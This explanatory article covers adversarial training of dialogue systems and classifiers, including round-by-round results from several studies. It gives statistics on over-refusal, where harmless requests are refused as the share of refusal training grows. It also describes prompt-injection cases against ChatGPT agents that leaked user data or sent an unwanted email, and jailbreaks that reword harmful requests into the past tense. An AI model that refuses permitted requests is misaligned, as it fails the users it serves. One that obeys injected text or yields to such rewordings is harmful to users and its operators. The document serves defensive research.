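# Training dialogue systems on the attacks they discover themselves

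## The training loop and its parts

Adversarial training of a dialogue system means training it on inputs that have already made it fail. An attacker, which may be a person, a crowd or another model, looks for such inputs. The developers pair each input with the answer the system should have given, train the system further on these pairs, and have the attacker try again on the new version. The system being trained is called the defender, the person or program that decides whether it failed is the judge, and one pass through the cycle is a round.

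A case from ChatGPT shows why developers repeat the training loop. Radware, a web security firm, found that ordinary text such as an email could make the assistant send private data to an outsider. OpenAI fixed this weakness, called ShadowLeak, The Record reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported ZombieAgent, a new attack that again took data from services such as Gmail and Google Drive, in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Radware described ZombieAgent as an evolution of ShadowLeak, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported.

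A developer can put a fix in the software around the model, such as a filter on outgoing data, or in the model itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing both for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent (a model that clicks, types and sends mail for its user). The training loop changes the model itself. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets so that the program predicts text well. Further training on chosen conversations, called fine-tuning, shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses.

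Both ChatGPT attacks were prompt injections, meaning text that gets a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, where a user's message tries to override the instructions of the company running the service, from indirect ones, where the text is in a web page, file or email that the model reads during a task. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO because it followed instructions in an email in the inbox. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants help that the model's rules forbid and words the request to get it.

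### One round, step by step

Let $\theta_0$ stand for the defender's parameters before any adversarial training, and $S_0$ for the attack set, which starts out empty. In round $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$:

1. The attacker writes $n$ inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$.
2. The defender, with its current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$, answers each input $x_i$ with a response $r_i$.
3. The judge $J$ examines each input with its response and returns $J(x_i, r_i) = 1$ if the defender failed, 0 if it did not.
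4. The developers supply a correct response $r_i^*$ for every failure: a refusal, or the user's original task carried out as though the injected text were absent. The pairs $(x_i, r_i^*)$ form the round's batch $B_t$ and join the attack set, so that $S_t = S_{t-1} \cup B_t$.
5. Training on $S_t$, or on $B_t$ alone, usually mixed with ordinary conversations, moves the parameters from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$.
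6. Round $t+1$ begins against the defender with parameters $\theta_t$.

Developers differ in which data they use for retraining at step 5. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, retrained on the data from all rounds so far. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that beat the current agent. The newest batch is smaller and targets the agent's current weaknesses, while the full set guards against losing what the agent learned in earlier rounds. At step 4, reinforcement learning, explained below, can use a score for the defender's response instead of a written-out correct response.

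Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, in effect ran a single round. They took 100 harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, refused when asked directly, and had a model reword each one up to 20 times with a simple grammatical change. At least one rewording worked for 74% of the requests. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the share of refusals in the training mix, with ordinary conversation making up the rest.

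| Refusals in the training mix | Harmful requests on which a rewording succeeded | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The right-hand column shows over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble attacks. It has to be read alongside the middle column because a model that refused everything would score zero on attacks. Here, going from 2% to 5% refusals eliminated the remaining successful attacks but added 16 percentage points of wrong refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this trade-off. The zeros cover only the kind of rewording in the training data, so they don't show whether the model now resists anything else.

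The middle column is an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the judge. Here, a harmful request counts as a success if any of its 20 rewordings gets through. On GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, 57% of requests got through with one rewording each and 88% with 20. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 20 attempts would almost always succeed, so some requests must be far more resistant than others. The choice of judge changed the figure about as much. The 88% comes from using GPT-4 as the judge, while a rule-based check gave 73% and the open model Llama-3 70B gave 65%.

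### Where the loop came from

Dialogue research took the scheme from a programming contest. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) found that security contests rewarded breaking software and rarely tested whether people could build it securely. Their contest had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a specification, such as one for a simulated bank and cash machine that had to communicate safely. Other teams then inspected the code and submitted test cases that exposed defects. In the last phase, the builders repaired their programs. The judge at the breaking stage was mostly automatic. For an ordinary bug, a test case counted only if a reference program passed it and the program under attack failed it.

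The scoring discouraged attackers from repeating an easy success, a problem that recurs in every later version of the loop. Each breaking team could submit only a limited number of test cases against any one program. If $N$ teams found the same defect, each got $1/N$ of the points, so a team earned more points for a rare find than for a common one.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, applied the contest to language processing. Builders made systems for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Breakers took a sentence from a supplied collection and changed it slightly, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong, which would show the limits of what it could handle. Most breaking was manual, but a team from the University of Melbourne used reinforcement learning to choose which words to change,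 and people checked the grammar and the labels. There was no fixing phase. Two years later, Dinan and colleagues restored that phase as retraining, replaced the research teams with crowdworkers, and repeated the whole sequence in a loop.

### Attacks written, kept and met in use

Ruef's contest also left unusually complete records of what happens between an attack and a repair. Ruef and colleagues report that 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases in spring 2015. The automatic judge rejected 15,314 and left 9,482. Builders dealt with 2,252 of those through 375 fixes, or about six successful attacks per fix. Anyone who counted only successful attacks would have badly overestimated how many different weaknesses the attackers had found.

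The same gap exists in dialogue, and a little notation keeps it in view. Call $P_{\text{written}}$ the distribution of attacks the attacker writes, that is, how often each possible input turns up in step 1. Call $P_{\text{kept}}$ the distribution of attacks that survive to step 4 and become training data. Selection links them:

$$P_{\text{kept}}(x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{written}}(x)\, q_t(x)$$

Here $q_t(x)$ is the chance that input $x$ gets through the filter in round $t$: the current defender fails on it, the judge marks the failure, and the input obeys whatever rules the developers have set. (Such rules matter with a machine attacker. Wallace and colleagues automatically reject attacks that alter parts of the scene no real outsider could touch, because their attacker would otherwise collect rewards for cheating.)

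The formula implies that an attack the attacker never writes has zero probability of entering the kept batch, however good the filter is. An attack that the defender has learned to withstand also drops out of the kept batch, even if the attacker still writes it, so a developer who trains only on the newest batch stops training the defender against that attack. A biased judge also distorts $q_t$ by adding inputs that were never failures to the attack set or leaving out some that were.

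$P_{\text{use}}$ is the distribution of attacks that the public makes on the finished system. Outsiders pick their own goals and can target the released version, which no attack in the training data did. Developers cannot sample from this distribution before release, but afterwards they can add techniques from real attacks to the training loop, as OpenAI does. The system trains only on attacks from $P_{\text{kept}}$, and a falling success rate for the same attacker describes $P_{\text{written}}$, but users want to know about $P_{\text{use}}$. Mode collapse, the shrinking of an attacker's output to a few kinds of attack, makes these three distributions differ more.

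### The worst case, and what stands in for it

Ideally the defender would train against the worst attack possible, and then the distributions would not matter. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this ideal for image classifiers, which often give a wrong label after a change to the picture too small for a person to see:

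$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary data. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel by more than a small fixed amount, and $\delta$ is one such change. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ gets the label more wrong. In the loop, the attacker carries out the inner maximum by finding the most damaging permitted change for each image. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over images, and retraining carries out the outer minimum by searching for the parameters that make this average smallest. If the whole expression were close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network.

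Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network. The loop puts in its place whatever this attacker happens to find, and trains on

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,r^*)\sim S_t}\big[L(\theta,\, x,\, r^*)\big]$$

where the average now runs over the attack set. Whatever the attacker finds is one of the permitted inputs, so the loss on it can never exceed the maximum. That makes every attack a lower bound on the worst case. A successful one proves that a weakness exists; a failed one proves only that this attacker, with this much effort, did not find any.

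With images, there is some reason to think the bound is close. For each of a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues searched for a change that would raise the network's loss, starting from 100,000 random points around the image, and the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that other attacks using the network's gradients (the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss) would do little better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Even so, their network for small colour photographs was only 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

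The image formula fits dialogue much less well. An attacker can send more or less any text a person could, not just small changes to a known example. Text is also made of separate words, so the attacker cannot adjust it gradually in the most damaging direction. And, as Dinan and colleagues point out, a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning a great deal. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a slightly altered request may be harmless and deserve an answer. This is why the loop needs a judge and the image formula does not.

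### Reinforcement learning and adversarial policies

Much of the recent work trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which the learner improves through trial and reward without being shown correct moves. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. It acts until an episode ends, such as when a game or an attack is over, and then receives a number, the reward. Training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of the rest. The attacker's actions are the words it writes, and its reward comes from the judge's verdict. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning because an attack on a browser agent may take many steps before it becomes clear whether it worked, and the method can learn from such late and rare signals.

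The phrase "adversarial policy" comes from this setting. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) used simulated robots that play simple contests. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had become good at the game through self-play against earlier versions of its opponent. It was then frozen, and a new blocker was trained purely to beat it. Because the runner no longer changed, it was effectively part of the blocker's environment, which turned a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Training the blocker took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

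The new blocker won 86% of its matches, against 47% for a normal opponent, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning entirely through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the blocker's wins, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches.

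Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the original had, by lying in the way and tripping the runner. They found this somewhat encouraging, because the new blocker had to make physical contact, whereas the old one only had to be seen. Retraining also made the runner worse against a normal blocker. A runner retrained on the adversarial blocker alone lost its ability to handle a normal one, and a runner retrained on both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining.

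## Three rounds of human attackers in dialogue safety and Adversarial NLI

Two experiments from 2019 ran the loop for three rounds with crowdworkers as the attackers. Both reported scores for successive versions of the defender on each round of attacks, so readers can check whether training on one round improves the defender's performance on the next.

### An offensive-language classifier

Dinan and colleagues' defender was a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. To make its first version, $A_0$, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then had to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that they themselves considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They had two tries at each point, so they could learn from the first verdict. Half the time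 the interface also gave them a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

In round 1 the workers attacked $A_0$. Retraining on their successful messages produced $A_1$, and in round 2 a message counted only if it got past both $A_0$ and $A_1$. In round 3 it had to get past $A_0$ and $A_2$. Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks, which Dinan and colleagues mixed with nine times as many harmless chat messages. They held back a tenth of the mixture for testing, so each round's test set contains 100 attacks. For comparison, they trained another classifier, $S_3$, on a separate set of 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat.

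The scores below are F1 scores for the offensive class, multiplied by 100. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged messages that are offensive and recall $R$ is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Test | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Offensive messages written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
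| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

On round 3, $A_3$ scores 59.9 and catches 50 of the 100 attacks, while $S_3$ scores 13.7 and catches 8, although both trained on the same number of offensive messages. Ordinary offensive messages are therefore a poor substitute for attacks as training data. But $A_3$ had also trained on 800 other attacks from the same round, so its score measures how well it catches attacks similar to those it trained on, which is easier than catching whatever the workers would have tried next.

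The zeros result from how the tests were built. In round 3, $A_2$ flagged about 81% of the messages workers submitted, and only those it missed could enter the test, so its score of zero doesn't measure how good it is.

$A_1$ is more informative, because it was not in the loop in round 3. It catches 22 of the 100 attacks, even though it was trained on only part of $A_2$'s data. Those 22 messages exploited something peculiar to $A_2$, perhaps a side effect of retraining or an accident of where its decision boundary fell. The other 78 fooled $A_1$ as well. With only 100 attacks, the split is rough (the true share caught by $A_1$ could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%), but an attack set evidently contains both weaknesses shared by several versions and quirks of the version the workers were attacking. Fixing those quirks does little for later versions, which may not have them.

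The workers' success rate while they were writing is a better measure of progress, since nobody had filtered those messages yet. The share of messages that got past the newest classifier fell from 74% in round 1 to 32% in round 2 and 19% in round 3. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6.

Dinan and colleagues then showed workers the start of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, which $A_3$ still classified without the conversation. Now 78% of messages got past the classifier. "Reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult only if the other person has just said they love to read, and $A_3$'s input did not include that earlier message. Three rounds had made the classifier much harder to fool with a single message but had barely improved it on replies that depend on context, because workers had been unable to write any. A new BERT classifier that took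 the conversation as a separate input scored 66.4 on these attacks, against 59.0 for the same design without the conversation.

The workers' methods changed in the single-message rounds too. When they had no classifier to beat, 18% of their messages contained a term from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. In samples of 100 messages of each kind, 19% of the round 1 attacks used figurative language, compared with 11% of the messages written with no classifier to beat, and 14% contained insults that take some knowledge of the world to recognise, compared with 8%.

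The three rounds lowered F1 on the original task from 83.3 to 78.0. $A_3$ found more of the offensive Wikipedia comments than $A_0$ did (86% against 82%), but its precision was lower. Harmless comments flagged by mistake, the classifier's equivalent of over-refusal, made up about 29% of the comments $A_3$ flagged, compared with about 15% for $A_0$.

### Adversarial NLI, step by step

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of loop on a far larger scale, collecting about 169,000 examples for natural language inference (NLI) rather than dialogue. In NLI, the model reads a short passage, called the context, and a sentence about it, called the hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One context describes a 2004 horror film that is a remake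 of a 1978 film with the same title. A worker in 2019 wrote that the film was both 41 and 15 years old. This is true in a sense, because the original was 41 years old and the remake was 15, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

A single attack went as follows:

1. The writer received a context and a label, and had to write a hypothesis for which that label was right.
2. The model labelled the hypothesis, and the writer saw the probability that it gave to each of the three labels.
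3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in round 1 and up to 10 times afterwards.
4. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why the label was correct and what might have misled the model.
5. Two other people then labelled the pair without the model's involvement, with a third brought in to settle disagreements. Pairs on which the verifiers could not agree went out.

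The verifiers check whether the model was actually wrong, a judgment that Dinan's set-up left to the attacker. A writer who misreads the context will disagree with a correct model, and without verification that disagreement would look the same as a successful attack.

Nie and colleagues built the test sets only from hypotheses that the model got wrong and the verifiers confirmed. The training sets also included hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, and nobody checked the writers' labels for those. These unchecked examples made up more than four-fifths of everything collected. In a comparison of equal-sized training sets, the confirmed errors were much more useful than the unchecked examples.

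The defender in round 1 was a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, two standard collections of inference examples. For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family, and added the round 1 attacks and another collection, FEVER, to the training data. They also trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random each turn, so that writers couldn't keep exploiting one model's oddities. The round 3 copies were also trained on the round 2 attacks. Contexts came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

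A model can learn how particular workers phrase things instead of learning the task, so some workers' hypotheses appeared only in the test sets.

### What the scores can and cannot show

The table gives accuracy on each round's test. A model that guessed would score about 33, because the three labels are equally common.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data (defender in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
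| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (defender in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 (defender in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

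In the last column, RoBERTa scores 22.1 on round 3 with no adversarial training data, 20.4 after training on the first two rounds, and 44.4 only after training on round 3 itself. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training on the first two rounds of attacks did not help RoBERTa with the third.

The face value is misleading, though, because of how the test items got there. Let $c$ be the model that the writers were attacking and $m$ the model one wants to assess. Every item in the test is one that $c$ got wrong, so the score of $m$ estimates

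$$\Pr(m \text{ is right} \mid c \text{ is wrong})$$

This score is zero if $m$ and $c$ are the same model, however good the model is. If their errors were unrelated, it would equal the accuracy of $m$ on everything the writers produced. Most pairs of models fall in between, and the more alike two models are, the lower the score. The copies of RoBERTa in round 3 differed only in their random starting points, which is why one of them can score 20.4 instead of zero. They had already learned from rounds 1 and 2 when the writers tried to fool them, so the test excludes any hypothesis that this training helped them label correctly.

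The same effect inflates the jump to 44.4. A newly trained model makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, so it gets right some items the old one missed even if it's no better overall, much as $A_1$ caught 22 attacks that $A_2$ had missed. A fair measurement of the finished RoBERTa would have required writers to attack it in a fourth round, but the experiment stopped at three.

Comparing BERT and RoBERTa when both are trained on the same data, including FEVER and all three rounds, gives a rough idea of the size of the distortion. RoBERTa is about 5 points better than BERT on ordinary MNLI examples and 16 points better on round 1, where the writers were attacking BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where they were attacking RoBERTa, its lead shrinks to less than a point. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers found examples that RoBERTa struggles with in general, and that the two models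 have different weaknesses. A ranking of models on this benchmark therefore depends partly on which model the writers were attacking.

BERT therefore better shows what carries over from one round to the next, since attackers stopped targeting it after round 1. Its accuracy on round 3 rises from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is only chance level, with training data from the first two rounds, and then to 46.1% with round 3's own data. Similarly, its accuracy on round 2 rises by 3.7 points with round 1's data and by another 12.6 with round 2's. Rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia, so the unfamiliar kinds of text in round 3 can't be the main reason earlier attacks helped so little.

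Quantity may be part of the reason. Round 3 has about 100,000 training examples, while the first two rounds have 62,000 between them. But Nie and colleagues found the later rounds' data more useful even after cutting the rounds to equal size. BERT also scores below chance on rounds 2 and 3 before any adversarial training, so it must share many of RoBERTa's errors and is not an independent check. I would still put more weight on BERT's small gains than on RoBERTa's flat scores.

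### Learning the task or learning the writers

There is another reason to be careful with the 44.4. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that received only the hypothesis. Without the context, nobody can know whether the hypothesis follows from it, so any score above chance must come from the writers' habits, such as putting more negations into contradictions.

| RoBERTa, all training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
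|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

On rounds 2 and 3, models that read the context score about two points higher than models that see only the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the tests are. They rule out bad training data because RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial examples still gets 86% on MNLI. That is a fair defence of the data, but it doesn't establish how the full model reached 44.4% on round 3. A hypothesis-only model trained on ordinary data scores 32.2% there, which is chance level, and training on the attacks raises it to 42.8%. So a model can score almost as high as the full model by learning the writers' habits, without reading any contexts. The full model may well reach its answers differently, but these scores don't show whether it does.

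Roughly four-fifths of the gain from adversarial training carries over to writers whose work appears only in the test set, which is some reassurance that the model did not just learn the habits of the writers it trained on. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa scores 31.4 on the test-only writers' hypotheses and 31.1 on the full test. After all three rounds, it scores 49.7 on theirs and 53.7 overall. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but the gap appears only with training, as one would expect if the model had picked up some writers' habits.

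### How often the writers won

The rate at which writers succeeded avoids the problem of selected test items, as it did in Dinan's experiment. The first row below counts every hypothesis on which the model disagreed with the writer, and the second counts only those where the verifiers confirmed that the model was wrong.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
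| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Share of apparent errors confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Mean tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The fall from 18.3% to 8.1% can't be credited to the attacks from round 1, because too many other things changed at once. RoBERTa replaced BERT, FEVER joined the training data, and writers faced a changing set of models instead of one. Writers were also paid more and had ten tries instead of five, which could lower the rate by adding failed attempts on difficult contexts. In round 3, the new kinds of text raised the rate slightly.

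The cleanest comparison available is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3. The model family, the number of tries and the type of text stayed the same, and the main change to the defender was another 45,000 training examples. Confirmed errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. This is a modest improvement, much smaller than the drop from 74% to 19% seen by Dinan and colleagues, whose classifier started with no defence against this kind of attack.

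From round 2 onwards, about half of the apparent successes were not confirmed (third row). Unconfirmed cases (the first row minus the second) made up 11.4% of all hypotheses in round 1, 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3. The writers' own slips and debatable labels therefore declined only slightly, while genuine errors fell by more than half. As a defender gets better, a growing share of its apparent failures will be the attacker's mistakes. How this affects training depends on how the developers handle wrong labels.

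### Did the writers change their methods?

If a defender learns to resist one kind of attack, writers are likely to switch to another. To check this, Nie and colleagues sorted 500 hypotheses from each round by the reasoning they required. In round 1, 38% required reasoning about numbers and quantities, often dates and ages, compared with 32% in round 2. For round 3, the paper gives 10% in its table and 17% in its text, and the table's average of 27% fits the lower figure. Nie and colleagues interpreted the changes as compatible with writers having to be more creative against a stronger model.

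Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all 3,200 items in the development sets (held-out items like those in the tests) using a finer scheme of 40 categories. One linguist did the labelling, which took several hundred hours. A second expert labelled 200 of the items and agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main categories. By their count, numerical items fall from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3, so the drop in round 3 is real, though smaller than in Nie's table.

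But it probably comes from the type of text and has little to do with the defender. Wikipedia articles, unlike fiction, tend to open with dates. Of the Wikipedia items, 39.7% involve numbers, against 17.2% of the news items, 10.5% of the how-to items and 3.5% of the fiction. Rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia, and combining their figures with these implies that about 40% of the Wikipedia items in round 3 still involved numbers. Writers kept attacking with numbers where the text contained them. Williams and colleagues warn that the type of text probably has a large effect on how to read their results.

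There is better evidence for a rise in what Williams and colleagues call "basic" reasoning, which covers negation, comparison, idiom and similar staples of language. Its share rises from 31% in round 1 to 41% in round 2 and 50% in round 3. By the same calculation as before, its share among the Wikipedia items of round 3 is about 42%. So writers used these devices more in round 2 than in round 1, although the type of text was the same, and most of the later rise came from the new texts. But the model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa between rounds 1 and 2, so the round 1 training data may not have caused the first increase.

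The benchmark was very hard for models of the time. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, did little better than chance. That result is too old to indicate anything about current systems. Researchers still use the data. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes round 2 among its tests of small models, and *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3 to study how best to use limited prompt space for worked examples. In security research, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with three inference models, two of which were trained partly on Adversarial NLI.

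### Attacking the chatbot itself

In both experiments the defender was a classifier. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) had people attack chatbots instead. Dinan's workers had written offensive messages themselves and tried to get them past a filter. Xu's workers chatted with a bot for 14 turns, tried to get it to say something offensive, and marked each of its replies as safe or not. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations with several different bots. Xu and colleagues collected it in a single campaign without retraining between rounds.

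They also studied what made an attacker effective. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers catch easily. When new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects, the bots produced more unsafe replies and the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Workers did better later in a conversation, apparently because they had found that bot's weak points, and they also improved from one conversation to the next. Those who went on to do many conversations were already better than average in their first, so letting workers return concentrated the work among the more skilled attackers.

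The main defender was BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, combined with a classifier. Whenever the classifier flagged a message from either side, the system changed the subject. People judged the replies to 180 held-out adversarial conversations:

| System | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| With a classifier trained on earlier data, including Dinan's attacks | 87.2% |
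| With a classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% |

The last step is a difference of about 13 conversations out of 180. The 94.4% also comes from replaying conversations that workers had built against six other bots, including BlenderBot alone and BlenderBot with the earlier classifier. That puts those two at a disadvantage, for the same reason that RoBERTa did badly on its own rounds. Under live attack during the collection, 10% of replies from the system with the earlier classifier were offensive, compared with 29% from BlenderBot alone. Xu and colleagues advise against ranking systems by these live figures, because the workers' skill changed as the collection went on.

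The extra safety didn't seem to make ordinary conversation much worse. With the new classifier, the system changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies in friendly chats, compared with 2.6% with the earlier one, and people found it about as engaging as BlenderBot alone. The drop in performance on Wikipedia comments that Dinan and colleagues had seen was also avoidable. A classifier with better pretraining on Reddit conversations scored 85.0 on those comments after training on the same adversarial messages, above the 83.3 that $A_0$ had scored without that training.

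All of these gains came from a filter around the chatbot, but Xu and colleagues also tried to train the safe behaviour into BlenderBot itself. They used the earlier classifier to find offensive conversations in its training data and replaced the replies in those with a change of subject. The retrained chatbot gave safe replies in 75.6% of the test conversations, up from 55.0% for the original but below the 87.2% achieved with the same classifier as a filter.

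## Whether adversarial data helps on inputs no attacker wrote

Most messages to a dialogue system are not attacks. Training on examples chosen because they fool a model may make the system better at its task in general, or may only teach it the quirks of that model and its attackers. In the earlier notation, the training data follow $P_{\text{kept}}$, which may not resemble ordinary use.

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions for a contest to fool a question-answering model. They noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full" location of a TV show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", and they won because their own answer also mentioned the mysterious island. They admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably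 of little help in real life. A model retrained on these questions might just learn to give longer answers.

### Why a test made of attacks cannot settle it

A better score on attacks does not show that a model has learned the task, because the scores in the previous section depended heavily on which model the writers had been attacking. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect using a machine instead of human attackers. They took four standard test sets and an adversary model, trained many weak classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each example, and removed the test items that enough of these classifiers got right. They did this with 18 different adversaries and scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

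Most of the models score between 80% and 90% on MNLI, the inference collection. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model dropped several places when it had done the filtering itself, and none rose. Some of these changes in rank are noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items determine the order.

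Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and the stronger the adversary used for filtering, the less they had agreed about the examples that survived. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their evidence on human attackers is more limited, as they acknowledge, because few datasets contain attacks written by people. It still supports the same conclusion, since RoBERTa again did worse than most other models on the rounds of Adversarial NLI that targeted it. Testing whether adversarial data teaches the task requires items that people wrote without trying to beat any model.

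### Data collected against one model, used to train another

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran such tests for reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage by selecting part of the text. Workers wrote questions until the model got one wrong. They produced a separate set of questions for each of three models: BiDAF (an older and much weaker design), BERT and RoBERTa. Each set had 10,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

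The table shows how RoBERTa scored after training on each group, and after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. SQuAD and Natural Questions are both standard collections of questions that were not written to fool a model. The scores are F1 again, but here F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Attacks on RoBERTa |
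|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

Training on attacks against BiDAF helped with RoBERTa's weaknesses almost as much as training on attacks against RoBERTa itself (39.9 compared with 41.0). So the data can stay useful even to a developer who replaces the defender every few months. Not all of the score reflects learning, though, because when Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on all of SQuAD with a different random seed, it scored 26.7 on questions where the original had scored 5.9.

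The defender also has to be able to learn from the attacks, which BiDAF could not do. It scored 11.6 on attacks against itself after training on them, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

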